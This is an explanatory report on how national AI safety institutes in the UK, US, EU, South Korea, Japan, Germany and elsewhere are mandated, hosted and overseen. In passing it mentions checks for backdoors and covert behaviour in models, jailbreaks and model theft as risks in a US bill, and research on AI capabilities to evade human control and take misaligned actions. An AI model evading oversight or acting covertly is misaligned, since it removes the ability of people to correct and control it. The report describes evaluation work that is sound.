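# How National AI Safety Institutes Are Organised, Mandated and Linked to Data Protection and Public Compute

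## What national AI safety institutes are and which countries have them

An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that tests advanced AI models, researches their risks and advises government about them. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023. By December 2026, ten countries and the European Union had such a body, although a few were still closer to a programme or a first phase than to a finished organisation. Not all of them are called safety institutes. The British institute has replaced "safety" with "security" in its name, the American name contains neither word, and the EU's body is an office of the European Commission whose main task is to enforce a law.

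Most of the testing concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A model can therefore stop being a frontier model without changing, because newer models surpass it. The declaration that governments signed at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023 also covered narrower systems with dangerous capabilities, which still causes difficulty for people drafting an institute's remit. *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of genome language models, which learn from DNA instead of ordinary text and might help someone design a dangerous pathogen. An institute that looks only at general-purpose models would miss them, but one that interprets "frontier" too broadly could lose its focus.

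An evaluation is a structured test of a model. Testers pick a risk, such as help with a cyberattack, write tasks that stand in for it, run the model on them and compare its score with that of a person or another model. For instance, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested the hacking skills of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two leading open-weight models, which anyone can download. They performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Governments can use this gap to plan, because it gives them a rough idea of how soon a capability now behind a company's controls will be freely available.

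A data-protection authority is the public body that enforces a country's law on personal data, such as the CNIL in France. Its work overlaps with an institute's when test data or a model's answers contain information about real people. Pralle and colleagues report that German industry associations want their country's new institute to leave data protection to the bodies that already deal with it. Public compute is computing power for AI that a government owns, rents or subsidises. Large evaluations need a lot of computing power, and Pralle and colleagues count access to it among the reasons for the British institute's success.

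### Measuring, writing standards, enforcing

Governments can give an AI safety institute three different jobs. The first is to measure what models can do and how they fail. The American institute is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign systems and looks for backdoors and other covert behaviour in adversaries' systems. It recently evaluated GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026.

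CAISI also writes standards for how to test or secure a model, but it cannot compel anyone to follow them. NIST is taking public comments until 22 February 2027 on the center's draft practices for evaluating "uplift", which is how much more a person can achieve with a model's help than without it. If developers and outside testers adopt the same practices, their results become easier to compare.

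Enforcement is a different kind of work because it relies on legal powers over companies. Under the EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, the European AI Office can demand information from providers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. National regulators enforce other parts of the act. In Germany, the Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026) coordinates this work and supervises product sectors that previously had no regulator, while the financial and media authorities continue to supervise their own sectors.

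Whether one body should both measure and enforce is disputed. In its 2024 comparison, *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, the Brussels think tank CFG argued that the AI Office is not a safety institute. It was the only body in the group with regulatory powers, it had the widest scope, and the Commission had designed it for something else before giving it a safety institute's duties. CFG added that the office still had no head for its AI safety unit more than 104 days after its launch, whereas the British body had published a progress report and recruited well-known researchers within 81 days. That comparison covers only the first months, so it is weak evidence about the office today. The point about design matters more, because a company may speak less freely to a body that can fine it.

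The AI Office's powers may make companies guarded, but they also mean that the office does not have to rely on companies' goodwill. *AI Safety Institutes*, a 2024 article on the OECD's AI policy website, points out that the law guarantees the office comprehensive access to models. Institutes without such powers depend on developers voluntarily agreeing to give them access.

### From the first institutes to the Seoul statement

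The British institute began as a taskforce on foundation models that the government announced in April 2023. Ministers renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and turned it into the AI Safety Institute in November, around the Bletchley summit. The US government announced its own institute the same month and placed it in NIST. Japan set up its institute in February 2024.

In May 2024, at the next summit in Seoul, ten countries and the EU signed a statement of intent to support such institutes and build a network among them. The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The statement described the institutes' work modestly, as research, testing or guidance on AI systems already available to the public or on the market. Australia, France, Germany and Italy signed without having announced an institute,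 and Germany took more than two years to decide on one.

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, October 2024) is the fullest early description of the model. It compares seven jurisdictions and identifies the British, American and Japanese institutes as a "first wave" with common features. All three were technical bodies inside government with a mandate for the safety of advanced AI, but they had no regulatory powers and no general responsibility for AI in their country. Their work centred on evaluations, which supported three functions: research, standards, and cooperation with other governments, industry and society.

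The stated reason for the narrow mandate is that AI affects every sector, and the agencies that already oversee those sectors are better placed to deal with most of the consequences. The most advanced models, however, change so quickly that keeping up with them is a job for a dedicated body.

Araujo and colleagues collected several criticisms of the first wave of institutes. Some critics thought the institutes were too specialised and neglected fairness and bias, as well as national competitiveness. Some thought they duplicated the work of existing technical standards bodies. Others worried that close relations with AI companies, though useful for the work, might compromise the institutes' impartiality. Araujo and colleagues called their own description a simplified snapshot that might become outdated, and suggested that a second wave might give more weight to innovation and AI's benefits,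 with France and India as possible examples.

### The renamings and the German decision

Parts of this snapshot were out of date within four months. On 14 February 2025, at the Munich Security Conference, the British technology secretary Peter Kyle announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. In a letter to the chair of the parliamentary science committee, Kyle (2025) said the new name better described the institute's existing work on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* also announced a new team on criminal misuse, in partnership with the Home Office. A government statement quoted in GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* said the institute would not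 focus on "bias or freedom of speech". Critics of the first wave had already complained that fairness was getting too little attention.

UK AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, were still using the new name on 30 November 2026, in their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. Official web pages have differed on which department the institute belongs to. Its own website describes it as part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, while the government's AI Security Institute page has placed it in the Cabinet Office.

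In June 2025 the United States Department of Commerce renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said that national security had for too long been used as a cover for censorship and regulation, and the department gave the center a new task of defending American companies against burdensome foreign rules. In October 2026 CAISI became CAISSI. *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the federal government had by then adopted "super intelligence" as its term for artificial intelligence in general, and that some experts consider the term more aspirational than accurate. NIST had retitled its general topic page on AI in the same way by 30 September. In recent American documents, "SI" should therefore be read as ordinary AI, not machines that surpass people. The 2026 renaming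 seems to have changed the vocabulary more than the work, since the center already had the task of resisting foreign regulation in 2025.

Germany's National Security Council decided on 8 June 2026 to establish the German AI Safety and Security Institute (DE-AISI). It was to assess the risks of AI and examine laws for use in a crisis, according to Die Zeit's *Bundesregierung gründet Sicherheitsinstitut für künstliche Intelligenz* (2026). The government formally announced the institute on 31 August, and it started work in Berlin, according to dpa-AFX's *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start* (2026).

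For now DE-AISI is a virtual institute. Its core is staff and expertise at two existing agencies. The Federal Office for Information Security covers security, and the Bundesnetzagentur covers safety more broadly. Their early work looks at cyber risks and increasingly at loss of control over powerful systems, according to invest-in.berlin's *Berlin Gets Germany's New AI Safety Institute* (2026), which calls the institute AISI Deutschland. The institute has no regulatory role, although the Bundesnetzagentur does. Pralle and colleagues expect a second phase with a wider remit, including the opportunities that AI offers Germany, but the government has not set the limits of that remit.

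Of the traits that Araujo and colleagues identified in 2024, the lack of regulatory powers has changed least. The British and American institutes still have none, and the German government made the same choice. The tight focus on safety, another of those traits, has weakened. CAISI, the American institute, now also tracks international competition in AI and promotes American dominance of technical standards, which differs greatly from the Bletchley agenda.

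### The institutes in December 2026

| Country | Current name | Founding date | Main job |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | AI Security Institute (UK AISI) | November 2023 | Measurement: evaluations and research on risks and mitigations |
| United States | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | November 2023 | Measurement and voluntary standards |
| European Union | European AI Office | May 2024 | Enforcement of the AI Act, with evaluations of general-purpose models |
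| Japan | Japan AI Safety Institute | February 2024 | Measurement: evaluation methods, with research into possible standards |
| South Korea | AI Safety Institute | November 2024 | Measurement: evaluations and safety research |
| Singapore | Singapore AI Safety Institute | June 2022 as the Digital Trust Centre; safety institute since May 2024 | Measurement: research on testing, safe model design and labelling of AI content |
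| Canada | Canadian AI Safety Institute | November 2024 | Measurement: safety research and evaluations |
| France | National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) | January 2025 | Measurement: evaluations and security |
| Germany | AI Safety and Security Institute (DE-AISI) | Decision June 2026; formal announcement August 2026 | Measurement and advice to government; first phase only |
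| India | IndiaAI Safety Institute | Announced January 2025 | Research programme with partner institutions |
| Australia | Australian AI Safety Institute | Announced November 2025 | Measurement and advice to government |
| Kenya | None | No date announced | Member of the international network; no details of an institute |

The dates in the table mark different kinds of event. Singapore gave an existing research centre a new title, so its institute is either the oldest in the table or one of the first few, depending on whether one counts from the centre's founding or from the new title. In July 2024, before it created INESIA, France set up an AI evaluation centre with the computer science institute Inria and the national measurement laboratory LNE. The Canadian institute and the American center both use the abbreviation CAISI, which causes some confusion in documents from 2025 and 2026.

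India's institute is better described as a programme. Universities and other partners carry out its projects in a hub-and-spoke arrangement under the government's IndiaAI Mission, with a particular focus on Indian languages, data and social conditions. Kenya is the only African member of the international network, but it has published no plan for a body of its own.

China is hard to place in the table. A Chinese AI Safety Network brought several research organisations together in 2024. Araujo and colleagues found little government involvement in it and could not tell whether its listed projects were joint work or work the members would have done anyway.

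## Writing the mandate and choosing its legal basis

A mandate is the set of tasks and powers a government gives a public body, together with the legal or administrative act that grants them. Governments have founded AI safety institutes by executive or ministerial decision, by an article in a statute, or by creating a unit inside a regulator. The choice affects how soon the institute can start, how easily a later government can change or close it, and whether it can compel companies to do anything.

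### An executive decision: the United Kingdom

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has no founding statute. Ministers set up the institute seven months after announcing a taskforce, according to the dates in the OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026). Parliament did not have to vote, because ministers can create a unit inside a department on their own authority. The institute calls itself a directorate, meaning it is part of a department and has no separate legal existence.

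An institute founded this way is also easy to change. The 2025 renaming required only a speech and a letter. A new minister could narrow the list of risks, merge the institute with another team or close it. Parliament could object mainly through questions and its general control of spending.

A ministerial decision also cannot give an institute power over companies. A British public body needs an act of Parliament before it can fine a developer or demand a model from it. The UK AISI relies instead on voluntary agreements with developers.

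Labour once planned a firmer legal basis for the institute. Shortly after he became technology secretary, Peter Kyle told executives from Google, Microsoft, Apple and Meta that a coming AI bill would make it an "arm's length government body", according to eWeek. Ministers fund such bodies but do not run them day to day. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether the government planned to give the AI Security Institute statutory powers, the minister Feryal Clark replied that the existing expert regulators should regulate most AI systems at the point of use. In September 2026 the government declined to support the MP Alex Sobel's bill against superintelligent AI, but it was still "exploring" narrower measures on national security risks, as Figueiredo (2026) reports in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*.

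### An article in a statute: South Korea

South Korea opened its institute in November 2024, a month before the National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act. The act took effect in January 2026 and gave the institute a legal footing. The government did not have to wait for the legislature before hiring people and starting work.

Under Article 12 of the act, the Minister of Science and ICT "may operate" an AI safety research institute. The article treats AI safety as a state that protects people's lives, bodies and property from AI's risks and maintains the basis for trust in a society that uses AI. In paraphrase, it gives the institute these tasks:

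- defining and analysing risks to AI safety;
- research on AI safety policy;
- research on criteria and methods for evaluation;
- research on safety technology and standardisation;
- international exchange and cooperation;
- support for the safety measures that Article 32 requires of developers of very large systems;
- other AI safety projects that a presidential decree sets out.

The word "may" in Article 12 permits the minister to run an institute but does not oblige the minister to keep one. A hostile government could probably let the institute decline without amending the act, although it would need the National Assembly's vote to remove a task from the list. Adding tasks is easier, because the final item allows it by decree. Article 12 therefore protects the institute's tasks better than its existence, and a legislature that wants to protect both should write "shall".

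A statute can give an institute powers over companies, but only if the legislature includes them. Article 12 gives it none. Under Article 32, developers owe their duties to the minister, and the institute's role is to help.

### Japan's law, which leaves the institute where it was

Japan founded its institute in February 2024 without a new law. In May 2025 Japan's parliament passed an act to promote the development and use of AI. The act created a strategy headquarters under the prime minister and required the government to write a national AI plan. It does not mention the institute, so it gives the institute no statutory basis or powers of its own.

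The act may still have changed the institute's work. Article 16 requires the state to follow developments in AI, analyse cases in which improper use of AI has harmed people's rights and interests, and then give guidance or advice to developers and users. Ministries need technical help with these jobs, and the institute is an obvious source. Article 7 requires businesses that use AI to cooperate with government measures, but the act sets no penalty for refusing.

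A Japanese government could therefore reorganise the institute about as easily after the law as before it. However, the state's duty to investigate has become harder to abandon, whichever body carries it out.

### A unit inside a regulator: the European Union

The European AI Office's legal basis is partly a European Commission decision and partly the AI Act. The Commission created the office by a decision of 24 January 2024, before the Act became law, and presented its structure in May. The Act then gave the office tasks and powers. Article 64 provides that the Commission "shall develop Union expertise and capabilities in the field of AI" through the office. Article 88 gives the Commission the exclusive power to supervise and enforce the rules for general-purpose models, and requires it to entrust that work to the office.

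The AI Office is legally a function of the European Commission. The act's definitions treat every reference to the office as a reference to the Commission, so the powers to investigate and fine belong to the Commission. The office's AI safety unit does the work closest to that of a safety institute.

Setting up the unit was quick, but giving it powers took much longer. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 but could fine providers of general-purpose models only from August 2026. A government that already has an AI regulator could move faster by adding a testing unit through an internal decision and using the regulator's existing powers.

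The office's powers are also more durable than the office itself. The European Parliament and the member states' governments would have to amend the act to remove the powers, but the Commission can rearrange its own units without their approval. A future Commission could therefore shrink the team that knows how to test a model while keeping every enforcement power. A legislature that chooses this basis could guard against that by requiring the regulator to keep a technical unit with named tasks.

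Placing a unit inside a regulator does not automatically give it the regulator's powers. Germany's DE-AISI, whose later scope is still unsettled, is one example.

### The US attempt to put its center into law

Like the British institute, the American center began with an executive decision. MeriTalk notes that it survived the change from the Biden to the Trump administration. NIST now describes it as industry's primary point of contact in the US government for testing and joint research on commercial systems.

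Members of Congress have tried more than once to give the center a firmer legal basis. The House Science Committee approved *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024) in September 2024, but the bill went no further. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI endorsed it, even though such a center would test their models. On 18 June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), H.R. 9363, in the U.S. House of Representatives with co-sponsors from both parties. The committee approved it 29 to 0 a week later.

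Obernolte replaced the original text at the committee's session with the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026). It would give the commerce secretary 60 days to establish a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" in NIST. The new name would have kept the abbreviation CAISI, which the center was then using. (The drafters missed one line. The entry for the table of contents still has the old name, "Center for AI Standards and Innovation".)

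The center's director would evaluate models under voluntary agreements and assess systems from adversary countries. The director would also help NIST's laboratories develop voluntary standards, check whether companies adopt them, and compare American progress in AI with that of adversaries.

The committee's record of the session, the House Science Committee's *Full Committee Markup*, lists three additions to these tasks:

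- standards for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence;
- research on explaining and interpreting how models reach their outputs;
- assessment of trends in AI systems that do AI research autonomously.

Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, withdrew an amendment on child safety assessments. Obernolte withdrew two amendments, one for a larger budget and one on hiring more experts. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that committee chairman Brian Babin supported more funding than the bill's $20 million a year but wanted to settle the figure later.

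No further action had followed the unanimous vote by August 2026, according to the bill-tracking site Modern Action. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that in mid-September no AI safety bill appeared to have enough support to advance. President Trump opposed new restrictions on AI companies, and John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, did not expect a vote in the time available. A Senate bill also before Congress, S. 3952, has a section on the center under a title on voluntary standards.

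The White House acted first, announcing an executive order and an accord with industry on 29 September. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. The center became CAISSI in October, so the name in H.R. 9363 no longer matches the one in use. If the House and Senate do not pass the bill before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

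Even if enacted, the new section of law would expire after five years. That would outlast the present administration, but it is a weaker guarantee than "putting the center into law" suggests.

### Which risks to name

A mandate can list specific risks or define safety broadly. South Korea's article defines it broadly, covering lives, property and public trust, so the institute can take up a new danger without a change in the law. But this breadth also gives the institute little basis for turning work down, and an institute with a few dozen researchers has to turn down most requests.

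H.R. 9363 lists specific risks but lets the center define which AI systems it would cover. The bill names cybersecurity and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats as examples of risks to national and economic security. It also lists ways of attacking a model itself, including tampering, theft by extraction, and "jailbreaks", which are inputs that get a model to ignore its safeguards. The center would publish its definition of covered systems within 180 days, after coordinating with the intelligence and cybersecurity agencies among others, and could update it later. This seems a sensible way to handle the word "frontier", since a fixed technical threshold in a statute could be out of date before the next session of the legislature.

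The substitute text does not mention loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system, though the amendment on autonomous AI research comes close. A rival bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal explicitly covers it and would have the Energy Department test advanced systems for it. The UK AISI already works on loss of control without a statute. In a ministerial answer of March 2026, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the government described research on capabilities that could help AI evade human control and on how readily models take misaligned actions, which go against what people intended.

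The British case also shows how much outsiders read into a name. TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity* described the 2025 change as a definite shift towards cybersecurity. The institute's work on loss of control a year later suggests the shift was smaller than the headline implied. Because no law sets out the institute's mandate, however, outsiders have to infer its scope from speeches, web pages and answers to parliamentary questions.

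Drafters most often leave out the risks to fairness and child safety. The usual defence is that other agencies already cover them, which is more convincing if the government can name those agencies.

### Which tasks to include

Every mandate described here includes research. The term "standards" needs more careful drafting because it covers quite different activities. Araujo and colleagues distinguish the light-touch development of common procedures, as in Japan and the United States, from standards that feed directly into regulation, as in the EU. A mandate that only mentions "standards" leaves companies unsure which kind the institute will write. H.R. 9363 is fairly clear on this. The center would support NIST's laboratories, adoption would be voluntary, and the director would have to avoid unnecessarily duplicating NIST's existing AI work.

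An advisory role is easy to write into a mandate, but the rest of government can easily ignore the advice. The American bill is meant to prevent this by giving the director a place in any White House interagency process on AI policy and allowing the director to send assessments directly to the National Security Council. The UK AISI shares its findings with departments responsible for critical national infrastructure, but only by custom.

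Mandates most often lack incident analysis, the study of what went wrong after an AI system caused harm or nearly did. South Korea's Article 12 does not list it, unless one reads it into "analysing risks". Japan's act gives the job to the state in general. The EU has the clearest rule, since the AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office. In the United States, H.R. 9363 would let the center examine vulnerabilities and flaws but creates no channel for companies to report them. The same committee approved a separate bill, H.R. 9333, under which NIST would run a voluntary reporting programme.

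The reason to include incidents in the mandate is that tests find only the problems someone thought to test for. A record of failures in actual use can show testers what they missed. An institute can receive incident reports without enforcement powers, but unless companies are legally required to report, it will probably see only the incidents they choose to share.

### Whether to exclude enforcement

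H.R. 9363 explicitly denies the center's director any regulatory, rulemaking or enforcement authority. Under another clause, the center would need a company's consent to publish information the company provided, and no federal, state, local or tribal government could use that information to regulate the company's related activities.

The restriction on other agencies goes much further than denying powers to the center. Suppose a developer gives the center documents showing that a model can help with an attack on the power grid. The center could warn the developer and could probably brief other agencies, but an energy regulator could not use those documents to regulate the developer's conduct.

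The bill is less clear about the center's own test results. The clause covers information that a company shares or provides, while another part of the bill allows the director to publish evaluations. If the company lent the model, lawyers could argue either way about whether the results count as the company's information. The drafters could settle this by adding a sentence.

Obernolte is also working on a stronger mandate with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Their discussion draft of 2 June 2026, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), covers the governance of frontier AI and includes a section on the center. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the center would license independent auditors, and large developers would have to hire one and give it access to their materials. The auditors would report to the center.

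Developers would also have to report accidents to the center and face civil penalties of $1 million per violation, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. This would make the center part of an enforcement system in which private auditors did much of the checking.

Industry has objected to the plan's audits and data-sharing. Some safety advocates and Democrats dislike the plan because it would override state laws on AI development for three years. In July, Obernolte, Trahan and others introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which also provides for independent audits and incident reports. The Act's requirements would vary with the size of the developer, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

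### Arguments over a purely technical mandate

A purely technical mandate covers testing, research and advice, but not enforcement. Supporters can cite the March 2026 ministerial answer, in which the government said that the UK AISI's close work with developers had found many vulnerabilities, which companies including OpenAI and Anthropic fixed before releasing their models. This is the government's own account and gives no count, but the work it describes was useful and needed no legal powers. Enforcement would also bring hearings and appeals, and a small institute would have to find lawyers and other staff to handle them.

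There is also a political argument for a center without regulatory powers. Such a center won every vote in a divided committee, while bills with more force have struggled to find a majority. The companies' support for the 2024 bill fits this pattern, though a less charitable reading is that developers like dealing with a government body that cannot make them do anything.

The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* warned that piecemeal or superficial checks in the name of security could lead to systems being declared safe before they are ready. AI Now, a research group critical of the AI industry, wants evaluations to be insulated from industry partnerships, which is hard to achieve when an institute's access depends on good relations with developers. Senator Hawley welcomed the testing that the administration was already doing informally, but wanted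 a law to ensure that it continued.

Much of this disagreement depends on whether another body can act on the institute's findings. Germany has regulators with powers under the AI Act alongside DE-AISI, and the European Commission can act against providers of general-purpose models, so a purely technical mandate is reasonable there. The United Kingdom and the United States have no regulator dedicated to frontier models, so a developer that disagrees with a finding can often release the model anyway. A purely technical mandate leaves a gap in these countries, which the government should fill with either a regulator or specific duties on developers. It could also give the institute the power to fine companies, but that is probably not the best option if the institute would lose the cooperation it has now.

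### A checklist applied to H.R. 9363

The table shows how seven questions apply to the American bill, based on the substitute text and the amendments the committee adopted. The bill is not law, but it is more detailed than the mandates of most existing institutes.

| Question | What the bill provides | What a drafter could improve |
|---|---|---|
| Would closing the institute require a vote of the legislature? | Yes, for five years; then the section expires | Replace the expiry date with a compulsory review |
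| Does the mandate name the main risks? | Cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; trends in autonomous AI research | Name loss of control |
| Can the scope change as models change? | Yes; the center defines which systems it covers and may update the definition | Set a date for the first update |
| Does it cover research, standards and advice? | All three, with direct access to the National Security Council | Little |
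| Does it cover incidents? | Vulnerabilities and flaws, but no reporting channel | Link the center to the reporting programme in H.R. 9333 |
| Does it settle the question of enforcement? | Yes; the center has no such authority, and no government may regulate a company with information that the company provided | State whether the center's own test results fall under this restriction |
| Must anyone account for the institute's work? | The commerce secretary reports yearly to two committees of Congress on budget, goals and measures of progress | Require at least a summary of each evaluation, since publication is optional |

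## Choosing a host body and a reporting line

A new institute needs an employer for its staff, premises secure enough for confidential models, and someone to report to. Most governments provide these by placing the institute in an existing public body, its host. The host's rules largely determine how much the institute can pay and which secrets its staff may see. The reporting line is the chain of people who can give the institute instructions, and who could therefore interfere with its findings. An institute usually reports through its host, but in 2026 the Trump administration reportedly left the American center in its standards agency while asking the center's officials to report to the White House.

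### What each kind of host offers

| Host | Example | Main benefit | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry or central department | United Kingdom | Contact with ministers and classified work | Ministers control money and staff |
| Standards agency | United States | Reputation for neutral measurement | Distance from security decisions |
| Public technology agency | Japan | Technical staff and links to several ministries | Several ministries to satisfy |
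| Public research institute | South Korea | Laboratories and researchers from the first day | The host develops AI itself |
| University | Singapore | Freedom to publish and to recruit abroad | Poor setting for classified work |
| Coordinating body over existing agencies | France | Quick start without a new legal entity | No control over the experts' pay or time |
| Hub with partner institutions | India | Wide range of languages and expertise | Confidential testing is difficult |

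A ministry suits an institute whose main job is to advise the government. The staff are civil servants, so they can go through the same security vetting as colleagues who handle intelligence. Civil-service pay is an obstacle, but a government can make exceptions. Pralle and colleagues note that the UK AISI has a more competitive salary structure than the rest of the civil service. Independence is harder to arrange, because the minister who receives an unwelcome finding also controls the institute's budget. Canada and Australia put their institutes in their industry ministries, which are also responsible for promoting the AI sector.

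NIST, which hosts the American institute, CAISI, has worked on measurement since 1901 and does not regulate. Companies are used to sharing technical information with its laboratories, which should make them more willing to give it access to a model. But NIST is one agency within the Department of Commerce, far from the officials who make security decisions. CAISI also leads only unclassified evaluations, so it needs other agencies for tests that involve secret information about weapons.

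Japan placed its AI safety institute in the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body that already worked on cybersecurity and sits under the economy ministry. Several other ministries help steer the institute, which gives it contacts across government but also different priorities to reconcile.

South Korea's institute is part of the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a large state-funded laboratory. ETRI already had researchers, buildings and a payroll, which helps explain how the institute could open before the National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act. Since ETRI also develops AI, the institute may have to test its host's work.

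Nanyang Technological University hosts Singapore's AI safety institute. A university can recruit from abroad and let its researchers publish, which matters to scientists who might otherwise join a company. Academics also have some protection from pressure by ministers, although the government still funds the work. But few academics hold security clearances, and it is hard to keep an unreleased model secure on an open campus.

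France's institute brings together four existing organisations instead of choosing a single host or creating a new legal entity (Wählisch, 2026, *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries*). They are the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the computer science institute Inria, the measurement laboratory LNE, and PEReN, a government unit that analyses digital platforms for regulators. The institute can draw on staff they already employ, including people at ANSSI with experience of classified material. But these staff still have four different employers, so the institute cannot set their pay, and each employer can put its other work first.

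### India's hub and its partners

India spread the work more widely than France. Its programme is hub-and-spoke, with a hub under the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology that sets priorities and funds projects. The ministry invites proposals on specific topics, such as detecting deepfakes, reducing bias and making a model forget particular data, then chooses among the applicants. India's constitution lists 22 languages, and no single team could test models well in all of them.

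The hub model suits research on test methods and local harms better than confidential work on the newest systems. A developer that offered an unreleased model for testing would have to trust every partner that handled it, and the hub would have to check security at each site. Partners also depend on project funding, so a team may break up just as it becomes good at testing. Partners can probably speak more freely than civil servants, although the ministry decides whose project gets money.

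### Where the UK AISI sits now

The UK AISI now belongs to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister and coordinates government. In July 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham broke up the institute's original host, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), and divided its work among other departments. According to the UK government's fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), responsibility for the institute moves to the Cabinet Office, along with AI strategy and the use of AI in the public sector. The reference to DSIT on the institute's website is therefore out of date.

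Some descriptions place the institute in the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet (OPMC). The difference is small, since the OPMC contains No 10 and the core Cabinet Office functions that serve the prime minister and the cabinet. But the fact sheet assigns the institute only to the Cabinet Office, so "Cabinet Office" is the safer name.

The fact sheet places a new AI Taskforce in the OPMC to run the government's overall AI strategy and pursue the economic benefits of AI. Lord Vallance chairs the taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026). Ollie Ilott leads it as director general, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026).

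The move brings the institute closer to the prime minister. Its directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, addressed their letter of 29 November to Burnham, and No 10 published it the next day.

Until the end of September, Jade Leung was both the prime minister's adviser on AI and the institute's chief technology officer. She gave up both full-time posts for personal reasons and became the institute's vice-chair and the taskforce's security adviser, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, credited her with building the institute and establishing AI Growth Zones, areas the government has chosen for new data centres. An adviser with both roles can take a worrying test result straight to the prime minister, but she also has to help promote the industry whose products her colleagues are testing.

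The new host, the Cabinet Office, has a similar conflict because it now leads on AI adoption across the civil service. The institute might find a serious flaw in a model that the Cabinet Office is about to give to thousands of officials. Having both teams in one department might get the flaw fixed sooner, but would also give the department a reason to keep the finding quiet.

### CAISSI's vacant post and its line to the White House

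The American center has had more trouble with its leadership. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and dismissed him within days, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now also the center's acting director.

The reporting line was changing over the same months. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news website The Information, reports that around April Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to co-manage the center. By 12 October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House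 official said that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown the need for the change.

Four weeks later, two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked CAISSI officials to report informally to a White House office. Meanwhile, Trump had named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as his "AI czar" to coordinate federal work on AI. Outsiders will therefore find it hard to tell who is in charge of the center.

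These accounts rely on unnamed officials and differ on whether anyone would move, but they agree on the direction of the change. Their sources probably have different interests, since The Information spoke to officials in the White House and the Commerce Department, while the Associated Press spoke to people who had left the government. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about CAISSI.

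Critics of the arrangement fear that the White House could politicise decisions on matters from cybersecurity to bioweapons, and that officials could alter or tone down the center's findings to please the technology industry. The critics are not reporting that any finding has been changed, but outsiders would now struggle to notice such a change because the center has stopped publishing its research.

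Others reply that being closer to Trump could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. More prominence is plausible, since Kratsios and Cairncross take part in decisions that a unit inside NIST might only hear about later. More money is less certain, because Congress sets the center's budget and the White House can only ask for an increase. Members of Congress who come to see the center as a political office may be less willing to approve one.

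The center could also gain prominence without an informal reporting line. H.R. 9363 offers its director a place in White House policy discussions, which would give the center a hearing there without White House officials managing its staff. Congress would also know whom to question if a finding disappeared, which is difficult to work out when instructions pass through informal channels.

### Protecting findings from the host

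A stronger remedy would be an independent agency with leaders the president could not dismiss at will. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened this protection in the United States. These decisions include *Slaughter*, on the president's power to remove agency leaders, and *Loper Bright*, which ended the courts' practice of deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws.

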